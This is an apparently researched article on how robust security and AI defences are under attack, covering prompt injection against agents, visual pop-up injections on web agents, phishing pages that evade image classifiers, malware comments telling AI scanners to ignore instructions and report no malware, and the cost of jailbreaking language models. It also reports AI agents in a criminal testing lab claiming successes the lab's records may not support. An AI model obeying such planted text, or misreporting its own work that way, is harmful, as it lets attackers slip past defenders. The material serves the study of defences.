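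The search didn't need much computing power. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. However, it did receive each detector's confidence score, and a real attacker might never see such detailed feedback. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks as part of a larger set of defences.

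### Defences that act outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL. In CaMeL, one language model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text. An injection in that text can't change the program, so Nasr and colleagues' attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios they tested. The approach suits fewer tasks, because an agent sometimes has to read something before it can decide what to do.

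Progent also acts outside the model. It checks every tool call against a list of rules about what the agent may do. An ordinary program enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them as the agent works. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an injection designed to exploit this reliance on a language model. The injection presented the hostile action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The attacker knew how Progent worked but could not see inside the model. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs on parts of AgentDojo.

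| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The defence held, but the test was weak. The adaptive attack should have done better than the standard one, but on average it did worse. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the injection less forceful, so the agent ignored it more often. An attacker who used the better attack for each application would have had an average success rate of 4.8%. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, with no search for stronger versions. The workspace tasks did not test the defence, because the agent ignored the injections even without Progent. Under the standard attack, the average share of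 tasks the agent completed also fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors, who describe the result as preliminary, work for LaunchSafe, which builds products on this approach.

*INFUSE* (October 2026) was less encouraging. It tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each. In nine of the ten comparisons, the range of uncertainty overlapped with that for the undefended model. With a sample of 200, the uncertainty is up to about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a modest improvement. But if attacks often succeed without a defence, it should detect anything like the sixfold reduction that Narisetty and colleagues found. Both controls were adapted for the benchmark, so the result doesn't extend to every version of CaMeL or Progent.

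Another benchmark, *AutoDojo* (2026), automatically optimises injections against each defence, including Progent and CaMeL. To save money, it optimises injections against Progent while a cheaper model writes Progent's rules, then tests them with the model that Progent's developers used. This transferred attack could miss injections that optimising directly against the second model would find.

The clearest success was on a narrower problem, keeping chatbots from revealing secrets they had been given. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested defences against a language model that improved its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the chatbot to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search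 for a known secret, as it can for a banned phrase, without judging what the answer means.

### Agents that use the web

Some agents browse websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for these agents in November. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but leads to a hostile page or download. The attacker knows how the defence works but not its parameters, and has ten rounds to revise the pop-up's wording and appearance based on feedback. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the action the attacker wants, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before the defence raises an alarm.

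The study tested two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The fixed pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence and nearly as often with most defences, so that average is a poor measure of how much adapting helps. The few defences that had seemed to work are the informative cases.

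| Defence | Agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard's good result on the fixed pages was largely an accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check for visual complexity, which was triggered by plain borders in one agent's screenshots. The attacker could change the background.

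Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages, after which no attack succeeded. But they compare this 0% success rate with the detector's earlier results on the fixed pages, so this appears to be another static test, using attacks the detector had learned from. After retraining, false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other.

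### Judging a claim of robustness

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 for people who test defences or read about them. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. The version below keeps the items that apply beyond images and draws on the later studies to add points about graders, repeated attempts and human attackers.

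| Question | Sign of a weak test |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker know and do? | The claim describes no attacker, or one who has never heard of the defence |
| Did the testers adapt their attack to the whole defence? | They used published attacks with default settings, or only attacks from the training data |
| Does the attack work without the defence? | It fails against the undefended system too |
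| Does the adaptive attack beat the fixed ones? | A fixed attack does better, overall or on many individual items |
| Did the search run for long enough? | Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate |
| Does a larger allowance help the attacker? | Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change almost everything |
| Do gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones? | The gradient-free attacks do better, which suggests masking |
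| Did the testers combine different attacks item by item? | They ran near-copies of one attack, or reported only the best average |
| How many attempts does the success rate allow? | The report gives only the rate for a single attempt |
| Who decided whether each attack succeeded? | A model did, and nobody checked its decisions |
| What happens to ordinary inputs? | The report leaves out false alarms and failed tasks |
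| Have skilled people outside the project tried to break it? | Outsiders have no access to the code or a working system |

Access matters partly because independent checking is slow without it. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security.

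## What do attackers of deployed classifiers do?

The people who broke the defences in those tests were researchers and contestants whose whole aim was to break them. A phisher wants passwords, and getting a fake sign-in page past a detector is only one step towards them, so the phisher has no reason to use anything better than the easiest method that works. An assessment that searches for the best possible attack may therefore lead a defender to spend money on stopping attacks that nobody uses, while cruder ones keep getting through.

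Suppose a phisher can blur the logo on a page in one minute, and 20% of blurred pages get past the detector. Optimising a page against a substitute model takes an eight-hour day, and 90% of optimised pages get through. In that day, the phisher could get 96 of 480 blurred pages through, or an average of 0.9 optimised pages. A test that measures the worst result on each page would rank the optimised attack first, although blurring gets about 100 times as many pages through per day.

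Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He said that the expensive part for a criminal is the engineering, not calculating an optimised change, because the criminal has to build a tool that produces many different attacks with no shared feature for defenders to recognise. He also asked why a company should prioritise optimised attacks when many attacks of more common kinds already got past detectors.

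In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

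### Phishing pages that confused a detector

They then went to a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers, for tasks such as recognising logos and finding sign-in forms, and scores each page on how likely it is to be phishing. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with inconclusive scores to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most, 9,174 pages had inconclusive scores.

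Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the uncertain pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. The rejected pages had confused the detector for more innocent reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background that was missing from its training data.

The 100 evasive pages used simple tricks. Phishers changed the styling of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13, used a different logo on 12 and stretched the logo on 11. Some pages used more than one trick, so the counts for all the tricks add up to 147. Several of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

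The study is good evidence that phishers try to evade image classifiers and that crude methods have some success. It is much weaker evidence that they don't use better methods, because it drew on pages that the detector had sent to analysts. Suppose the detector allows pages that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.7 and sends the rest to analysts. A crude disguise that lowers a page's score from 0.95 to 0.5 sends the page to an analyst, where the study could find it. A disguise that lowers the score to 0.05 gets the page through without an analyst seeing it. The sample therefore favours disguises that partly worked over optimised attacks, which are designed to make the classifier confidently wrong.

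No one can prove from an image how its author made it. A phisher may have guessed that blurring a logo would help, or a program may have tried 100 distortions and kept the one with the lowest score. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. They still think guesswork is more likely, since simple methods worked and cost less. Another reason to think so is that a phisher can't see this detector's scores. To learn even its decisions, the phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

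Inspecting screenshots by eye may also have missed some optimised pages, because many attacks on image classifiers use changes too small for a person to notice.

### What researchers were studying instead

Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

| Feature of the paper | Share of the 88 |
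|---|---|
| Concentrates on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Considers evasion | 52% |
| Considers only deep learning (large neural networks) | 89% |
| Experiments on images | 63% |
| Considers malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experiments on a real machine learning system | 20% |
| Never mentions costs | 27% |

Only about four of the papers dealt with the kinds of classifier that companies most often use for security. Many deployed classifiers also use simpler methods, such as decision trees, and results about neural networks may not hold for those methods.

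The survey covers what researchers chose to study, so it can't show that their attacks would fail in practice. Image research is also closer to security than the 5% figure suggests, since the phishing detector consisted of image classifiers. But a phisher can crop a page or replace its logo, and a test that limits the change to each pixel would exclude those attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues say that each paper is correct individually, but object to the blind spots in the literature as a whole.

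### Unlimited access to an isolated model

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual test of evasion because it lets the attacker query a model without limit and gives the defender no chance to notice. The test also makes the model withstand every attack alone, although a real system has other protections around it, as Facebook's spam defences do. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source testing toolkit either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more accurate under attack.

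Their main example is a 2023 paper on a system for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open one patient's record and makes other requests to hide that one. The paper assumes that this person knows all or part of the access log and has white-box access to the detector, which a hospital's IT staff would normally control. An average week's log contained 82,498 requests, so knowing 30% of it would mean knowing about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would account for only 140. The doctor could learn about more requests by watching colleagues, but probably not enough to close the gap. A member of the IT staff might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

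Eykholt and colleagues also examined four case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In one, researchers found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had exposed its source code and credentials, which an attacker could have used to obtain its models. In another, researchers trained a substitute for the security company Proofpoint's email filter, using the scores that the filter attached to the emails it scanned. In the third, Kaspersky's researchers attacked the company's own malware detector. In the fourth, which was the only crime, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone in 2018 to feed computer-generated faces into a facial recognition system, and used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

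In all four cases the attacker could query the model freely or could have obtained a copy. Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders should make this harder, because an attacker who refines an input sends many similar queries. They simulated a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it is too similar to any of them. Without the monitor, a black-box attack on an adversarially trained image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials, after 72 queries on average. In 87 trials, the monitor caught the attacker before the attack succeeded.

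The attacker can evade this monitor by sending unrelated, harmless images between the probes. They report that the attack succeeds almost every time once the gaps are long enough, although the extra queries take time and perhaps cost money. A monitor also can't detect queries to a substitute model or to a bought copy, such as the patient specialist's. Their criticism is therefore strongest for a classifier that stays on the owner's servers and gives outsiders little feedback.

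### Messages to AI scanners

Since 2025, security companies have found malware that contains text addressed to an AI system. Analysts increasingly give suspicious files to a language model to judge or explain the code. An attacker can try prompt injection by adding a comment that is addressed to the model and has no effect when the program runs. Such a comment leaves little doubt that its author was trying to mislead an AI scanner, whereas a blurred logo might be bad design.

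In an early example from June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many detectors. The file contained text telling an AI model to disregard its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the file as a half-finished program that may have been an experiment. The text failed against both OpenAI models the company tried.

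By October 2026 there were many more examples. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from between January 2025 and July 2026, in four malware families, collected by Cisco's threat research group, Talos. One early sample, a simple program for controlling a computer remotely, contained a two-line comment that described it as doing harmless arithmetic. Over the next 15 months the comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

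Some of the attempts came from groups linked to states. In June 2026 SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described a program for stealing data from Macs, which the company attributed with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contained 38 fake system messages about things such as memory errors, meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reported that a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script, apparently hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to read any further.

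These reports establish what the attackers intended, but not that any AI tool was fooled. According to the AI-generated summary of the Mac malware in the OECD's incident database entry, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), the messages cause AI tools to misread the file or stop. SentinelLABS had said only that the attackers built them to do so. A count of successful attacks based on such summaries would include this one. Paganini (2026), in *macOS.Gaslight*, adds that conventional scanners, which inspect a file without running it, did not detect the program at the time. The malware did evade those scanners, but they don't follow instructions in a file, so this is not evidence of whether the fake messages worked.

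The best evidence on whether such text works comes from companies' own tests. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. He also notes that the text must be readable to influence a model, so a defender can always search for it.

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs other people's code on its network, found scripts with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that they were harmless. Its paper *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment on 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Researchers added between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments throughout each script and asked seven language models to judge the scripts. For the most vulnerable model, up to 20 comments lowered the detection rate from 90% to 67%. At 1,000 comments, most models treated the repetition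 as suspicious, and one flagged 91% of the scripts.

The size of a script affected detection more than persuasive comments did. The models detected only 12% to 18% of scripts larger than 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said, because harmless library code filled the space the model could read or buried the few malicious lines. The experiment varied the comments but apparently not the size of the scripts, so the large ones may have been harder to judge for other reasons too. Cloudflare also found that comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file, but size may explain part of this result, since comments are more likely to make up so little of a large file. Even so, the finding about size supports the practical objection, because adding a large library is easier than writing comments that persuade the model.

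Attackers of chatbots' safeguards also seem to use simple methods. Talos collected logs from criminals' computers, and Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that most of these criminals got what they wanted just by claiming to have permission. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them where Talos could get them, so more skilful attackers may be missing.

### A ransomware group's testing lab

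In June 2026 Sophos reported an attacker whose methods were closer to those of researchers. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the attacker's lab of virtual machines for testing malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These products watch a computer for signs of an attack, usually with both trained classifiers and fixed rules. The attacker wrote malicious programs, ran them against the products, studied the results and tried again. AI agents did much of the testing and coordination. Sophos linked the work to ransomware and data theft. The company's director of threat intelligence said in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) that the group was active and attacking organisations around the world.

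The group's attacks were adaptive, and it tuned them on its own machines, as the patient specialist would, though nothing in the report suggests that it calculated gradients. The lab produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. The AI agents reported that most failed at first but almost all succeeded after revision. Sophos says the lab's records don't necessarily support that claim. Sophos discovered the lab when files on one of its machines set off alerts, so at least some of the malware did not evade detection.

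The cases differ in who carried them out and in how much is known about the result:

| Case | Who was responsible | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint and Kaspersky detectors | Researchers | Successful demonstrations |
| Facial recognition in China, 2018 | Criminals | A successful fraud |
| 2025 malware prototype (Check Point Research) | Unknown, perhaps an experimenter | An attempt that failed on both models tested |
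| Copied comment (Fetterman) | At least four actors | Repeated attempts |
| Scripts with reassuring comments (Cloudflare) | Users running proxy services | An attempt that the company noticed; similar text fooled some models in its tests |
| Fake system messages (SentinelLABS) | Group aligned with North Korea | An attempt |
| Weapon request (ESET) | Group aligned with Russia | An attempt |
| Testing lab (Sophos) | Actor linked to ransomware | Systematic testing, with a doubtful claim of success |

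### How much do missing reports prove?

No attack in the table by criminals or state-linked groups is known to have used gradients. Defenders of worst-case assessment reply that this is weak evidence, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. It becomes known only if somebody discovers it by other means, works out the method and publishes it. Most reports also come from security vendors, which have good reason to publicise a novel trick but less reason to publicise one that beat their own detector.

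Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 optimised evasions in a year. For each one, there is a 2% chance that a defender notices it and identifies the method. If so, there is a 10% chance that the defender publishes it. On average there will be two reports, and the chance of none is about 14%. With only 100 evasions, the chance of no reports rises to 82%. At these rates, a year without reports would be fair evidence against thousands of optimised attacks, but almost no evidence against 100.

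A second reply is that attackers use simple methods only while those methods work. In the earlier example, blurring got 96 pages a day past the detector. If the vendor retrains the detector so that only 0.1% of blurred pages get through, the phisher will get about 0.5 pages a day past it by blurring, compared with 0.9 by optimising. Optimising is then the better choice, although it is no easier than before. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, expects attackers to adapt to AI-based defences as they have to every other defence of the past four decades.

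That history also supports the opposing argument. Phishers were still using decades-old tricks in 2022 because the tricks still worked. A phisher who can no longer blur logos can crop them, stretch them or leave them out. Optimisation would become worthwhile for the phisher only once the vendor had stopped all of these. The reply is therefore strongest for a defender who has already blocked the simple methods.

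Automation may bring that point closer. Berlin argued in 2022 that criminals would find it expensive to engineer a tool that produces many different attacks. Four years later, the ransomware lab was using AI agents to help build one, and Sophos concluded that such agents lower the barrier to entry. The lab's operators still had to direct the work and review the results. Biasini found that novices could produce malicious programs with AI but struggled to improve them, while skilled users achieved far more. Expertise also separated the leading teams in a 2021 phishing-evasion competition.

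Attackers without much expertise can copy other people's work. The agents in the ransomware lab were instructed to read security companies' research blogs and extract techniques to test. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one piece of text for misleading AI scanners to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed real-world use. A demonstration can thus become a real threat quite quickly, at least if attackers can reuse it just by copying a comment. Reusing an attack optimised against a particular classifier would usually take more work.

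### What would count against each side?

Those who start from observed attackers claim that optimised evasion is rare enough to be a low priority. A company could test this by collecting phishing pages that its detector confidently allowed and victims later reported. Collecting these pages would also fill the largest gap in the 2022 study. For each page, an investigator could make many random distortions about as large as the phisher's and measure how far each one lowers the detector's score. If the phisher's distortion lowers the score much further than nearly all the random ones, the phisher probably found it through some kind of search. If 300 randomly chosen pages included no such case, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reported pages were optimised. Finding that a substantial share were optimised, or capturing a criminal tool that trains substitute models,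 would be strong evidence against the claim.

Those who assess the worst case claim that fixing the weaknesses they find is worth the money, even if no criminal has exploited them yet. A vendor could test this claim by giving half its customers the detector that does best under adaptive attack and the other half the one that does best against recent criminal methods. If the first group lost more to attackers year after year, even after the vendor had blocked the usual simple tricks, it would be hard to justify choosing detectors by their worst-case performance.

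The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that companies with limited budgets may reasonably deal with common threats first. Eykholt and colleagues agree that only a robust model can stop an attacker who already has an adversarial input.

Companies see enough mass phishing and commodity malware to measure which methods cause losses, so observed behaviour is the better place to start for these attacks. A patient specialist, by contrast, attacks one firm once, perhaps without anyone noticing. A vendor could compare two detectors for years without recording one such attack, so it would have to rely on adaptive tests to judge how well either detector would stop one.

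## How much does a successful attack cost?

An adaptive test can show that a patient specialist would get past a detector, but not whether an ordinary phisher would try the same attack. That depends on attack cost, which is the money, time, queries and expertise an attacker spends to succeed. Once testers have found the strongest attack within an attacker model, they can use its cost to estimate how many real attackers would have the resources for it and would gain from it.

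If a phisher can get either 96 blurred pages or 0.9 optimised pages past a detector in a day, and a day of skilled work costs $400, each page that gets through costs about $4 if blurred and $444 if optimised. A phisher who earns $50 from each such page will choose blurring, but the difference would matter little to a spy who values access to one engineering firm at $1 million.

Apruzzese and colleagues start from the principle that an attacker with enough resources can defeat any system. A defence therefore works by increasing the resources an attack takes or by worsening the consequences of failure, such as getting caught. Defences also cost money, so a defender should estimate how many attackers one would deter before paying for it. For example, a defence that raises the cost of a successful phishing page from $4 to $40 deters only the phishers who earn between $4 and $40 a page.

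### Cost per attempt and chance of success

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. The attacker always makes a first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. The expected number of attempts N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, so

expected cost = c / p

At $2 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of a successful attack is $200. An attacker who spends $200 on 100 attempts still has a 37% chance of failing every time. To have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, the attacker needs 299 attempts, which cost $598.

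The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p never changes, and these assumptions can greatly affect the estimate. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan found that prompt injections succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16%, and an attacker would need around 645 attacks on average. But the result would also be 2.3% if the first attack succeeded in about one scenario in 43 and no attack could ever succeed in the others, in which case the estimate of 645 would be wrong for every scenario.

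Averaging success rates over easy and hard goals usually underestimates how many attempts an attack takes. If half of the attackers' goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half 0.1%, the easy goals take 10 attempts on average and the hard ones 1,000, so the average over all goals is 505. The average success rate is about 5%, which would suggest only 20 attempts.

Attackers who learn from their failures spend less than c/p, as in the adaptive searches described earlier. Defenders can raise the cost by closing accounts or retraining the classifier while the attacker is still searching.

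### Finding an attack and using it again

Finding an attack and using it have separate costs. If an attack costs F to find and r to use, and the attacker uses it n times before the defender blocks it, each use costs

F/n + r

An attack that costs $10,000 to find and $1 to use costs $10,001 if it works once, but an average of $2 per use if it works 10,000 times. This is why testers of language models concentrate on universal jailbreaks. It is also why defenders can make an attack uneconomic by noticing it quickly, even if it is no harder to find. People who copy an attack, as several malware authors did with the comment for misleading AI scanners, pay only the cost of using it.

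In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system gives separate scores, from zero to three, for ease of discovery and ease of deployment, as well as scores for the harm a jailbreak could do. The forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the system before then. A jailbreak that took experts months to find but works when anyone pastes it into a chat would be hard to discover and easy to deploy, and the difficulty of discovering it would offer no protection once someone had published it.

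### A contest that counted queries

Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries it takes. A 2021 phishing-evasion competition shows how misleading that can be. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and a page evaded the detector if that probability was below 0.1. Contestants could submit as often as they liked over 42 days, but ties went to whoever had made the fewest queries.

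Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest, and the fourth-placed team used 31 times as many. Submission dates that Apruzzese and colleagues obtained from the organisers show that the attack with the fewest queries was not the quickest. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, was the first to reach a perfect score and had finished by day 12. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, made their last submission on day 42. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its attack, which probably took little human effort.

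Apruzzese and colleagues report an eightfold difference in time between first and third place. Measured in person-days, the difference is sevenfold, since two people over 42 days make 84 person-days, compared with 12. Even that comparison is rough, because the winners waited to see how others did and nobody recorded the hours anyone worked.

Comparing the two attacks requires weighing queries against labor. The winners used 72 more person-days than the third-placed contestant and 288 fewer queries, so their attack was preferable only if avoiding a query was worth more than a quarter of a day's work. That value would be absurd for someone with a free account on a scanning service, but it could be realistic for an intruder who risks discovery with every attempt.

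The rules also affected how much effort people put in. The winners had planned to train a substitute model, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred. They relied instead on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. A criminal who wasn't competing for a ranking might well have trained the substitute model.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

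In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the cost of jailbreaking four leading language models (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers tried all 1,500 on each model, with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

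They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the 72 requests in at least one domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
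|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the total charge for using the model by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

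Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and that ten near-copies of a jailbreak reveal fewer weaknesses than ten different ones. They therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. This estimate is higher if the successful combinations resemble one another. For cyber requests on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24. The second estimate is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the eight-request test. The same experiment therefore produces estimates that differ by a factor of about 40, depending on how the attacker is assumed to work.

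These prices exclude the cost of building the toolkit and the red-teamer's pay. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. If each combination costs about the same to test, expert guidance lowers the average charge per universal jailbreak from $58 to about $5. But $53 would pay for very little of an expert's time, so someone who wanted a single jailbreak for Grok would do better to test random combinations. Hiring an expert becomes worthwhile when random combinations rarely work.

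An attacker who doesn't care which model helps will choose the one that costs least to jailbreak. Spending heavily to protect one model therefore does little to prevent misuse as long as another, equally capable model costs $58 to jailbreak. The cheapest option depends on the domain. FAR.AI claims in its announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested, but the paper found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

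These prices also go out of date quickly. The security vendor F5 ran its own tests in August, and its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) likewise ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later F5 table, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third.

### What an unsuccessful search rules out

FAR.AI did not spend $14,200 on each of the models that held out. The figure is a statistical estimate based on the absence of successes. If a random combination has probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the probability of finding none in 1,000 tries is

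(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. If p were any higher, a search of this size would have found at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below 0.3%. In general, the upper limit on p after n failures is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Each random guess has less than a 0.3% chance of succeeding, so an attacker who guesses at random needs more than 333 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues estimate that these would cost at least $14,200. This is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay less by succeeding with the first combination.

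The dollar figure is less reliable than the limit on p. The paper gives the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure evidently doesn't reflect each model's price per query. The success rate against Grok is at least 21 times the rate against the two strongest models (6.3% versus 0.3%), but the dollar estimates differ by a factor of about 245, so the higher estimate must also be based on a much higher cost for each combination.

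The 0.3% limit applies only to combinations drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool, not to those an attacker chooses deliberately. On Gemini, 46% of the combinations the red-teamer chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of random ones. Even with the limit, the pool could contain as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks, because it has over 100 million combinations. The red-teamer's 500 failures on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are informative, but they mostly reflect one person's ideas about what works.

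The result is even weaker evidence about attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Their combinations also used only one message and at most a fixed follow-up. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on a model could differ by as much as 55 percentage points between single messages and longer conversations.

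FAR.AI's grading model also missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, a combination that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the grader missed a third, the same combination would usually score too low. Complete answers are probably easier to recognise than partial ones, so the real effect may be smaller, but the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini is still weaker evidence than it looks. The problem probably matters less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 random responses from the earlier versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

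### Hours of red-teaming

Anthropic offers outsiders money to break the classifiers that guard its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of these classifiers. Participants tried to find one method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points on a checklist as an unprotected model's answer. A method that produced more than five such answers was a high-risk vulnerability, and one that produced all eight was universal.

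The oldest version used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Its replacement used a single classifier that read each answer together with its prompt. A two-stage version saved money by having a small classifier pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The production version replaced the small classifier with an even cheaper check on the guarded model's internal activity.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
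|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The production version had the lowest rate, but also the fewest attempts. If it had been as weak as the oldest version, participants would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and reduced the payment for methods that answered only some of them, which gave participants less reason to submit partial successes.

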